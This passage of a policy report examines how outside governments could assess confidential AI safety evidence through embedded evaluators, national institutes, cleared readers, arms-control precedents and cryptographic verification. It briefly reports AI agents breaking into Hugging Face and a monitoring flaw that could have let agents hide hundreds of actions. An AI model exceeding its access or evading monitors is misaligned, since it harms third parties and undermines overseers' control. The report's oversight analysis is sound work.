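| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

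None of the four is checking whether a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold. Their findings could help an outside state judge part of the safeguards, such as OpenAI's ability to notice a model acting against instructions, but the state will learn almost nothing from them about whether the model can help a novice grow a virus.

OpenAI also has a lot of control over who does the work and what they see. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also picks the employees Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or for security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.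 The rule is sensible, but Apollo would find it hard to contest a refusal without seeing the material.

Money seems a smaller problem, at least for Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire is closer to a supplier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

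The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for early warning. Suppose Transluce had been working under these terms in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical. Transluce could not have told the public about an alarming finding, but it could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is to receive the unredacted report. Transluce's published terms do not provide for sending that report to any government.

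Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. An outside state should read these disclosures before the findings.

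Evaluators had less freedom earlier in the year. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary of the full 61-page report that OpenAI received, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

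That review is good evidence that outsiders with internal access can find serious faults. It also supports Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues for wider access because tests of finished models could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development. One example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

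Critics say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat. They may have a grievance, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

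*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a foreign government whose hospitals use the model would be exposed until the flaw was fixed. The agreements could let evaluators privately warn affected governments that a problem exists, without describing how to exploit it.

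### The UN panel, the institute network and the Paris call

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through Resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They must produce an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research on non-military AI. The resolution gives them no right to a developer's unpublished test results and sets up no secure system for handling them.

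The panel could still use public material to assess whether a published testing method is sound, for instance whether written questions can show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Governments that distrust both American and British testers might accept the judgement of a panel with so many nationalities. To examine confidential evidence, however, the panel would need a new mandate, vetted members and the consent of whoever holds that evidence.

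The institutes in the government network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, have the right technical skills. They have run joint tests of AI agents, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation. But AISI's summaries of the network's meetings describe shared methods and open questions, not an exchange of secret results. The network is a forum for institutes with different legal powers and deals with companies, and at its founding it promised only to share results "as appropriate".

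Some pairs of countries cooperate more closely. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI's 2026 agreement with Australia's institute is much narrower, covering best practice and research findings. A state that signs an agreement with AISI should therefore check whether the agreement covers unpublished results about particular models.

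On November 9, 2026, governments and seven technology companies backed a common text at a remote meeting convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews (2026), citing the Élysée, reports that the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers committed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The text also supports independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, and the non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

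A directory could be very useful to states with no testing institute of their own. Much of the invented test file would qualify for it. But somebody has to decide what counts as non-sensitive, and if developers decide alone, the directory may fill up with reassuring results.

One remedy would be to list every test, including those whose results stay secret. Each entry could give the model, the subject, the date, the tester and any reason for withholding the result. A government could then see, for example, that a developer had run four biological tests and published the results of only one, and could ask an intermediary about the other three.

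### A checklist for judging an intermediary

An outside state can ask five questions of any body that offers to examine evidence for it. The table scores AISI and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, with 2 for an arrangement an outside state could depend on, 1 for a partial arrangement and 0 for no arrangement.

| Question | What would earn 2 | AISI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a legal right of access? | A law or treaty obliges the developer to open its files | 0: relies on companies' goodwill | 1: has an agreement for six weeks, but OpenAI decides on further requests |
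| Can it publish a negative finding? | It needs nobody's consent | 1: has published damaging results on named models, but sits inside a government department | 1: controls its report, apart from redactions and the ban on internal-only models |
| Who pays? | Several states, and no developer | 1: one government | 1: takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Does it have mixed nationality? | Rules guarantee places for people from outside states | 0: a national body | 0: an American non-profit whose embedded staff OpenAI must approve |
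| What happens if it loses access? | It must announce the loss promptly, and has a means of appeal | 0: nothing prevents a repeat of the 17-day gap | 1: can report refusals and appeal to a board committee |

The checklist measures how far a body can act independently, and Transluce scores 4 out of 10 to AISI's 2. An outside state must also check whether the body has tested the right thing. AISI tests dangerous capabilities, while Transluce is spending six weeks on a different subject. The scores are therefore more useful for finding out what to fix than for choosing between the two.

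Legal access is the hardest weakness to fix. Parliament could give AISI power over companies that do business in Britain, but that power would have limited force over an unreleased model in an American data centre. The developer state would probably have to grant any right of access that works in a crisis, either in its own law or by treaty. Including foreign staff would be easier, since AISI could invite specialists from outside states to join particular tests if the companies agreed.

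AISI could publish a list of the new models it has been able to test before release, and update it whenever a company or government blocks a test. Announcing a loss of access this way would take almost no effort and reveal nothing hazardous. The September request became public through a leak to the press. Until AISI commits to publishing such a list, an outside state that hears nothing from it about a new model shouldn't assume that anyone independent has tested the model.

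## Sending cleared national representatives to read the evidence

A state that doesn't trust any available intermediary can ask to send a cleared representative. Its government then relies on a person it chose, and only a few people see the answer keys. But the representative can't show anyone at home the evidence for her conclusions.

Governments already send cleared representatives to read two kinds of secret that resemble parts of an AI test file. NATO countries read American information about nuclear weapons, and governments in trade disputes read the business secrets of each other's companies.

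### From the security agreement to the reading room

The two states must first agree on how the recipient will protect what its reader learns. NATO, for example, has general security regulations for classified information, and in 1964 its members added stricter rules for American atomic information. Under NATO's *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, the United States shares what it considers necessary for purposes such as defence planning, training and assessing a potential enemy's nuclear abilities, but only if it determines that this won't create an unreasonable risk to its own security. Recipients may use the information only for NATO's defence work.

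An annex lists the kinds of information the United States may share, such as the effects of nuclear explosions and the safety features of particular weapons, and excludes anything about military reactors. The annex was secret until 2000. An AI agreement could publish its list, so citizens would at least know what kinds of evidence their government can see.

Joining NATO does not automatically give a state access. Croatia joined in 2009, but President Obama did not send Congress the papers for admitting it to the atomic agreement until September 2013. The White House's *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (2013) includes his written finding that sharing with Croatia posed no unreasonable risk. Congress then had 60 days of continuous session to review the papers.

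The developer would not be a party to an AI agreement between governments, and its test file is not automatically classified. Before foreign representatives could read the file, the developer state would also need the company's consent or a legal power to open it, as well as any export licence its own law requires.

The outside state then nominates and vets its reader. In NATO, her own government investigates her background and decides whether to clear her. Even with clearance, she can read atomic information only if her duties require it, regardless of her rank or post. The United States may also specify which categories of people can read the information it supplies. It could, for instance, admit military planners and exclude scientists.

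Trade disputes give the holder of the evidence less control over who reads it. The United States and the European Union argued for years at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. Each side had to rely on figures that its manufacturer would not want competitors to see, such as actual selling prices and production costs. The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* reproduces the rules for this evidence that the panel hearing one stage of the Airbus case adopted in July 2012. The WTO's *United States*, on American tax incentives for large civil aircraft, shows that the panel in a later dispute also adopted special procedures.

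The Airbus rules separated business confidential information, whose disclosure could harm its owner, from highly sensitive business information, whose disclosure could cause exceptional harm. Each side could name up to 30 officials and 20 outside advisers to read the highly sensitive material. The other side could object to an outside adviser, for example because of a conflict of interest, and the panel would rule on the objection within ten working days. Outside advisers could not work for an aircraft maker, its suppliers or an airline. An AI agreement should exclude anyone who works for a developer, and probably stop readers from joining one for a few years afterwards.

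Once the holder has accepted her, the representative signs a secrecy undertaking. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* sets out the minimum that American agencies must tell people before first giving them access to NATO secrets. For a representative reading AI evidence, the undertaking should also specify what she is allowed to say afterwards. The Airbus rules are a useful precedent because they stopped either side from marking a general legal conclusion as confidential, even if it rested on highly sensitive data. A government could say, without giving the prices, that the figures showed a producer undercutting its rival.

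She then reads under supervision. In the Airbus case, the European Union kept a copy of its highly sensitive data at its delegation in Washington for American readers, and the United States kept a copy of its own at its mission in Brussels for the Europeans. This let each side control its secrets without making the other's lawyers cross the Atlantic. The rooms were open from nine to five on working days. Readers could not bring recording or transmitting devices, and had to sign a log of what they read. They could leave with handwritten notes, or with aggregated figures they had produced on a computer with no network connection.

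A developer state could keep the scores, the topic list and most of the safeguard results at its embassy in the outside state's capital. The answer keys should stay in one place, because each extra copy raises the risk of a leak. The rule on notes would also have to be stricter than for an aircraft maker's pricing history, which nobody could copy out in full by hand in an afternoon. A laboratory method can fit on one handwritten page, so any notes on the answer keys should stay in the room.

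### How originator control limits the report home

Originator control still applies after the representative goes home. NATO headquarters may pass American atomic information to the members that need it, unless the United States has ruled this out. But a Dutch official who receives it may not share it with a Belgian official, even one with the same clearance, unless the United States authorises it.

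The restriction covers the information as well as the document. Notes on atomic information heard in a meeting or seen on a screen must carry the same markings as an original document, and so must extracts and translations. Copying a Secret document normally requires American approval, and only the United States may lower its classification. NATO members would have to keep protecting the information even if they ended the agreement.

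Suppose that 25 of the 200 questions in the hypothetical biological test draw on classified American data, and the representative suspects that one of the answers is wrong. The best person to ask might be a virologist in her own country's defence laboratory, but she is not allowed to ask him, even though he has a clearance. She is also not allowed to compare notes with a reader from an allied country who has seen the same file. If she explains her doubt in her report, the whole report may have to be kept in a safe that her minister might not be authorised to open.

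The rule is well justified, because without it the United States would have to consider the security of every government a recipient might choose to help, and would probably share much less. But many of its worst effects on a representative reading AI evidence arise because nobody asked for permission in time. Before she travels, the developer state could approve a short list of people at home who may read her full report, including the minister and at least one scientist. It could let readers from different countries confer inside the reading room. It could also agree that her totals may include the classified questions, since a score on 200 questions does not reveal the content of any of them. She could then put her doubts about particular classified questions in an annex, so that the main report could circulate more widely.

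### What people affected by a secret file must be told

Courts in security cases have faced a similar problem for decades. In Britain, the government can ask a court to restrict a terrorism suspect on the basis of evidence that neither he nor his lawyer may see. A special advocate, who is a security-cleared lawyer, reads this secret ("closed") evidence and argues on his behalf. The House of Lords explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* that once the advocate receives the closed evidence, she may not talk to him unless the court permits it. If the evidence includes a claim that he met someone in Leeds in March, she cannot ask him where he was that month without permission.

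In 2007, Canada's Supreme Court reviewed a system without special advocates and found that a judge who reads the secret file alone cannot make up for the lack of a challenge from someone who knows the case. Chief Justice McLachlin asked, "How can one meet a case one does not know?", in a passage that the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The following year, Canada introduced special advocates, who need a judge's permission to discuss the case with anyone after reading the confidential material.

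*A and Others*, decided in February 2009, concerned eleven foreigners whom Britain had detained without charge as suspected international terrorists. The government said it had told each of them why he was suspected and as much of the evidence as it could. The court accepted that evidence could stay secret if the open allegations were specific enough to answer. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates can look for an alibi. But the hearing was unfair if the open material contained only general assertions and the decision was based solely or to a decisive degree on the secret material. In some of the cases, the government had disclosed that money had moved through a man's accounts but not the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The court held that this was not enough.

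A few months later, the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders, which restrict suspects. According to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*, the Lords treated it as definitively resolving the issue. Less disclosure may be enough when nobody's liberty is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an employment claim about security vetting, the UK Supreme Court considered special advocates a sufficient safeguard.

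The limit on special advocates suggests that a national representative should do as much of her consultation as possible before she reads the AI evidence. Her government can collect questions from its hospitals, its cyber agency and anyone who tests AI models while she is still free to discuss what the questions mean. *A and Others* also suggests that her report should be specific enough for the developer and the affected businesses to answer. For example, they can check a claim that users can get past the model's filters in a particular language, but they can't answer a report that says only that the model is dangerous.

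The WTO applied a comparable standard to documents. Whoever redacted a submission had to leave enough for "a reasonable understanding of its substance", and the panel settled disputes about whether a summary was detailed enough. The panel could also reject a confidentiality marking, and the party that supplied the information then had to relabel or withdraw it. The public version of the US Trade Representative's *First Written Submission of the United States* (2019), from a later stage of the Airbus case, marks deletions with brackets, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

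The judge and the WTO panel can both read the secret material and overrule the side that is hiding it. If two governments arrange a reading between themselves, nobody has that power. The holder could strike out the most important paragraph of the representative's report, and she would have no one to appeal to. The agreement should therefore name a few people, cleared by both governments, who can settle such a dispute within days.

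### Reading the eight-item file

Suppose the developer state admits a representative who has tested AI models for her health ministry, along with a virologist to advise her, and gives them four days to read the evidence.

| Item | What they do | What they may take home |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and rationale of the threshold | Compare it with the confidential attack pathways | Whether the pathways support it |
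| Summary scores | Recalculate them from the marked answers | The scores and margins of error |
| List of test topics | Look for missing subjects | Broad headings and the number of gaps |
| Task texts and answer keys | Read a random sample | How many questions were wrong or irrelevant; no notes |
| Elicitation methods | Question the testers | Hours, tools and whether the testers missed an obvious technique |
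| Transcripts | Read a random sample that they draw themselves | How often the answers would help a novice |
| Safeguard test results | Watch the testers try the remaining way past the filters, including in their own language | Success rates for each language |
| Model access | Bring sealed questions and watch the testers run them | The result, without the model's answers |

In the invented file, the developer labels 140 of the 200 questions relevant, and the model answered 65% of those correctly. The two readers do not have time to judge all 140 properly, so they draw 50 at random. Before they see which ones the model got right, they decide that 15 would be useless to a weapon maker. The model answered 28 of the other 35 correctly, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Biologists with doctorates averaged 57% on the same 35.

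This estimate is rougher than one an international body could make with more staff and time, but drawing the questions at random matters more than the size of the sample. The result would show very little if the developer had picked the 50 questions.

The readers then turn to the one filter bypass that the developer hasn't fixed. It works in 3 of 20 attempts in English and 14 of 20 in their own language.

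### Three reports to the minister

The representative could report a bare conclusion:

> I have read the file. The model has crossed the developer's biological threshold, and its safeguards are not good enough for release in our country.

The minister could take inexpensive, easily reversed precautions on this basis, such as alerting public health laboratories, keeping the model out of government departments and asking the developer to delay its release. He would find it much harder to justify banning a model that thousands of businesses use, because he doesn't know how close the decision was or what the developer would have to change. If an ally's representative reached the opposite conclusion, he couldn't tell whether she had read different evidence or judged the same evidence differently.

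A reasoned summary could go further without containing a single question or method:

> The model has probably crossed the threshold. We read a random sample of 50 of the 140 questions the developer considers relevant and found 15 of the 50 useless to a weapon maker. On the other 35, the model scored 80%, give or take 13 points, and biologists with doctorates scored 57%. The testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. The one remaining way past the filters worked in 14 of 20 attempts in our language and 3 of 20 in English. We watched the testers run the model but did not run it ourselves.

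The minister could now refuse to allow the model's release until the developer fixes the gap in his country's language, then send someone to repeat the 20 attempts. The developer could dispute the finding by running the same check. The minister could use most of this text to defend his decision to parliament, but he would have to keep the language figures confidential until the fix was in place, because attackers could learn from them where to try.

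The summary still hides something that would affect his decision, because the two readers disagree. A summary with dissent would add:

> My adviser does not think the model has crossed the threshold. In 9 of the 40 transcripts we read, it made the same mistake, at a stage where a novice would not notice. She believes most novices would fail because of it, but I believe an attacker would find the mistake by asking a second model to check the answer. The developer could test this in about a week by having another model review the transcripts. We agree about the gap in the filters.

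This version lets the minister make a more precise decision. Both readers want the filters fixed, so he can insist on that immediately. He can make the wider restriction temporary and ask for the second-model test before deciding whether to extend it. If the test shows that other models miss the mistake too, he can lift that restriction while still acknowledging his representative's concern.

The undertaking should entitle the representative to report the conclusion, the figures in the longer versions and the dissent, subject to a quick check for hazardous details. It should also protect the adviser's right to have her disagreement included. A developer state may prefer to release only the conclusion because it reveals least, but the figures are counts and percentages that would not help anyone build a weapon, and the dissent does not identify the stage at which the model went wrong.

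### The UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada have an AI arrangement that comes fairly close to this. On October 13, 2026, they renewed a 2024 partnership between AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will share sensitive reporting through appropriate channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They will also set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods.

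The governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement doesn't say whether visiting staff could read a developer's confidential evidence, or what they could report to their own governments.

A Canadian on an exchange at AISI could learn almost everything a cleared representative would. She would work beside the testers for months, so she could judge their competence much better than she could in four days in a reading room. But her position would be awkward if she found something alarming. She would presumably be working for AISI, and the companies that let it test their models might object if she briefed Ottawa on an unreleased one. If a test used classified American data, originator control would stop Britain from sharing it with her without American permission. The Five Eyes channels would make it easier to ask for permission, but Washington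 could still refuse.

Coordinated evaluations might avoid some of these difficulties. If the Canadian and British institutes each wrote and ran half of the tests on a model, Canada would have its own results and would need to read only the British half. But the developer would have to give both institutes access to the model, which is more to ask than admitting one visitor.

The partnership also builds on a long history of sharing secrets. Two governments without cleared staff, secure channels and some experience of trusting each other with secrets would probably need years to make a similar partnership work, even if they copied the text of the announcement.

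### Vetoed nominees and unqualified readers

The holder of the evidence can make the arrangement useless by rejecting every representative who would understand the evidence. It may have honest reasons, since a government could nominate an intelligence officer who wants the model's unpatched exploits more than he wants to know whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. But an outside state cannot easily tell an honest refusal from an obstructive one, especially if the holder gives no reasons.

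The WTO's approach, with limited grounds for objection and a neutral decision, is fairer than leaving the choice to the holder. But it is slow for this purpose, since ten working days is more than half the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its verdict. States should submit several names each year, before any file is in dispute, so that objections are settled by the time a reader has to travel. If the holder later rejects every name, the outside state should announce this. The refusals would be good evidence that the agreement isn't working, though only weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

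The Airbus rules gave governments outside the dispute much less access. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea took part as third parties, with an interest in the case but no claim of their own. None of them could see the highly sensitive information. Each could name at most five people to read the ordinary confidential passages in the main submissions. An outside state worried about a foreign AI model is in much the same position, so developer states may offer it similar terms.

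Even an accepted representative may not know enough to challenge the evidence. A diplomat with the right clearance could confirm that the file exists and that the totals add up, but she wouldn't notice that 15 of 50 test questions were irrelevant to making a weapon. A virologist would notice that, but might not be able to tell whether the testers had prompted the model badly. Nuclear inspectors partly solved this problem by borrowing nationals of weapon states who already knew how bombs worked. A country sending people to read AI evidence needs at least two kinds of specialist, and many countries have few qualified people who are willing to go and could get clearance.

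NATO's atomic rules would make the shortage of experts worse, because a member state may give the information only to its own nationals. The WTO rules allowed governments to hire outside advisers, so a small state following them could send a foreign virologist. Those advisers had to be subject to an enforceable professional code, or work under someone who was. This suits lawyers, who can lose their licence for breaking a confidence, but most scientists have no licence, so the agreement would need contracts and criminal penalties instead.

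A government can test its readers before it relies on them. It could give them four days with a harmless file and see how many planted errors they find, such as mislabelled questions, an inflated margin of error and a transcript that doesn't match its score. If they miss most of the errors, the minister should give less weight to their report that the real file looked sound.

Readers may also be accused of breaking the rules. During the Airbus case, the European Union alleged that the United States had gained unauthorised access to its confidential information, and the panel ruled on this in June 2013. A few months earlier, it had ruled on whether the United States had to return or destroy confidential material from the original proceedings. These issues arose even though both governments were wealthy and had experienced lawyers and detailed procedures. An AI agreement should require logs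 good enough to clear a wrongly accused reader.

### Decisions that a government cannot explain

Suppose the minister restricts the model, a company that depends on it takes him to court, and the judge asks for the evidence. In a British closed hearing, the government can show a judge the secret file, but this government doesn't have the file. Originator control may also prevent its representative from describing it, even to a judge with a clearance. If so, the court would have to either trust a report whose reasons nobody in the country is allowed to examine or overturn the restriction.

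It is unclear how much disclosure a company could demand. *A and Others* concerned people who had lost their liberty, and *Tariq* suggests that courts may accept less disclosure in other disputes. But a government is more likely to win with the reasoned summary than with the bare conclusion, because the summary gives the company something specific to answer. The detainees, similarly, could answer a stated place and date but not a general assertion.

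The difficulty is worse if the state has no choice about what to do. An agreement might require every government that sends a reader to restrict a model once most readers find that it has crossed the threshold. A minister whose own representative disagreed would then have to close a service that his voters use, based on a file he can't see and arguments he can't repeat. States should not accept such an obligation unless the agreement also guarantees a public statement of the reasons.

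After a favourable report, the developer could tell customers that the country's experts had inspected the model and raised no objection. If someone later used the model in an attack, the government would struggle to show what its representatives had been told. The agreement should forbid the developer from citing a visit as approval. The representative should also settle the wording of a public summary before she leaves the building, while she can still check it against the file.

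Her full reasons also need to be kept somewhere. The Airbus rules required most people to return or destroy confidential documents once the case was over, but the WTO's staff kept a copy of any confidential final report in a sealed container inside a locked cabinet. An AI representative could leave her unredacted report with a neutral custodian on similar terms. The agreement would have to specify who could open it and when, for instance a cleared inquiry after an attack, and the developer state would have to consent to those terms before she writes the report.

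## Checking a claim without seeing the hazardous details

An intermediary or a cleared representative has to read dangerous material to report on it. But an outside state may need only one fact from that material, such as whether a model scored above the developer's cut-off. Arms inspectors have worked out ways to establish such facts while the host keeps the details hidden, and AI researchers have recently tried similar methods on language models.

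### What a host may hide from inspectors

The simplest method is managed access, in which inspectors enter a sensitive site after the host has covered or locked away its secrets. For chemical inspections, Part C of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets the host take any measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still fulfils its duty to demonstrate compliance. The host can identify equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that allow them to finish effectively and on time, and must consider any suggestions the host makes, at any stage, for protecting such items. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

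A host that won't open a door has to show in another way that nothing prohibited is behind it. Older treaties spelled out some alternatives. Greco explains that under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the host had to prove that a covered object was not a missile subject to the treaty, for instance by partly uncovering it or letting inspectors measure or weigh it. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the host could keep inspectors away from covered objects and from any container with a side shorter than two metres. Its escorts only had to declare whether any weapons limited by the treaty were inside. A declaration is much weaker evidence than a measurement, because a host that is cheating will also lie in its declaration.

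Suppose visitors to an AI company want to confirm that the testers switched off a model's filters for a capability test. The company could mask the questions and answers but show the settings, and let the visitors choose which runs to replay. If it needs to hide the settings too, it should offer other evidence. If it offers none, the visitors should report that they couldn't confirm the claim.

### Two rehearsals with a pretend bomb

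*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes how they practised managed access on a mock nuclear weapon. In June 2009, Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that was checking the dismantlement. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes as they left. The hosts also supplied the equipment and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals on doors and containers, the inspectors added a blob of glue and glitter to each seal and photographed the random pattern. By the end, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, although the inspectors couldn't seal some covered tools that might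 have concealed stolen material.

A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went much worse. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. The hosts gave the inspectors no plans of the building and would not discuss how the weapon's container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on the container, or whether the host could fool the detector. They also left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

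The two countries concluded that unplanned visits are unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. An AI agreement should therefore list in advance what a developer may mask and what it must show instead. The 2015 report also distinguishes trust in the other side's motives from confidence in one's own ability to notice cheating. It warns that friendly relations can lead inspectors to mistake trust for confidence. Visitors to an AI company could easily make the same mistake if their hosts are friendly.

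### Measuring plutonium behind an information barrier

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put plutonium from weapons programmes under permanent international monitoring. Ordinary inspection instruments would have revealed secrets such as the plutonium's exact composition. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could not pick up anything classified. They found none, so they let a sensitive instrument take a full measurement behind an information barrier that displayed only an agreed answer.

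*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the resulting design, the AVNG. It measures the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container, then checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as it is in weapons), and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. The inspector sees a yes or a no for each check. The computers have no hard drives and keep secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone interferes with the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

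American experts built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. They spent a lot of time tracing faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the machine displayed no diagnostic information. Smith writes in *AVNG* that a Russian weapons laboratory later built the AVNG with American money. *AVNG System Demonstration* reports that the laboratory showed the machine to American and Russian observers in June 2009.

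By then the project had been over for seven years. In November 2001 the two governments had been close to agreeing on a model text for using the system, but they lost interest under Presidents Bush and Putin. In 2002 they declared the work a success and ended it. Their working group had found no technical obstacle. An AI barrier could fail for the same reason, because a developer state might pay for research and then decline to be inspected.

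Norway and Britain built a simpler barrier. It shows a green light if a sealed container holds the declared type of radioactive material, and a red light if the material is absent or there is too little of it. It then deletes the data. It worked all four times on the cobalt in the 2009 exercise. In 2012 the two countries tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams. They improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014, but in 2015 they still described it as a research tool.

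Neither barrier could show that a container held a nuclear weapon. A green light shows only that the contents are consistent with one, a limit the British and Norwegian teams call the "initialization problem". The Trilateral Initiative avoided the problem by not trying to establish that any item was a warhead. An AI barrier could similarly show that some model scored below a cut-off without showing that it was the model the company meant to sell.

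### Why both sides must trust the same device

The host of a nuclear inspection worries that the inspection device contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to always show a green light. If either side supplies the device alone, the other has good reason to reject it. Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, concludes that such a device is useful only to the extent that both sides trust it.

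Norway and Britain therefore designed theirs together, using cheap commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away to check for alterations. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The team also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to authenticate.

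The AVNG had an open mode in which inspectors could see all the raw data. They could measure unclassified plutonium in open mode, then repeat the measurement in secure mode and check that the answers agreed. The measuring equipment receives no signal indicating the mode, so it should behave the same in both. But the unclassified plutonium may be quite unlike the material in a weapon, so a device that measures the former correctly could still be wrong about the latter.

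AI inspectors could use the open mode to check the sealed system by running an open-weight model through it and comparing the score with the one the model gets on their own computers. A mismatch would reveal a fault or fraud before anyone relied on the system to test a secret model.

### Comparing warheads without recording the design

An information barrier still takes a secret measurement, which a faulty device could leak. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads. It compares an item with a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine.

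The host shines neutrons through each object onto a grid of detectors that it has secretly preloaded with counts. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 100 at a denser point. The host preloads the first detector with 700 and the second with 900, so both finish at about 1,000. With a genuine warhead, every other detector also finishes at about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at the first point, that detector finishes at 1,150, and the inspectors can tell the object is not genuine.

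A dishonest host could choose preloads that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors that it claims are identical, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object. A host that has tailored one set to the fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a one in a thousand chance over ten rounds. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, so it doesn't solve the initialization problem.

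### Committing to a model and a test

An AI developer can cheat by changing the model, the questions or the pass mark after seeing the result. A cryptographic commitment exposes such changes. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

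Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, and the test's author publishes a hash of a file containing the questions, answer key, marking rules and cut-off. The hashes don't reveal the weights or the file's contents, but anyone who later receives either one can recompute its hash to check that it hasn't been changed.

Short secrets need extra protection. If the author commits to a whole-number cut-off between 0 and 100 by hashing only that number, an outsider can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the number before hashing prevents this.

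A commitment doesn't prove that anyone ran the committed model on the committed questions. That requires either a secure enclave or a mathematical proof.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, and outsiders can use the manufacturer's published certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the signed report, which prevents a dishonest operator from replaying an old report (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without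 Exposing the Model*, 2026).

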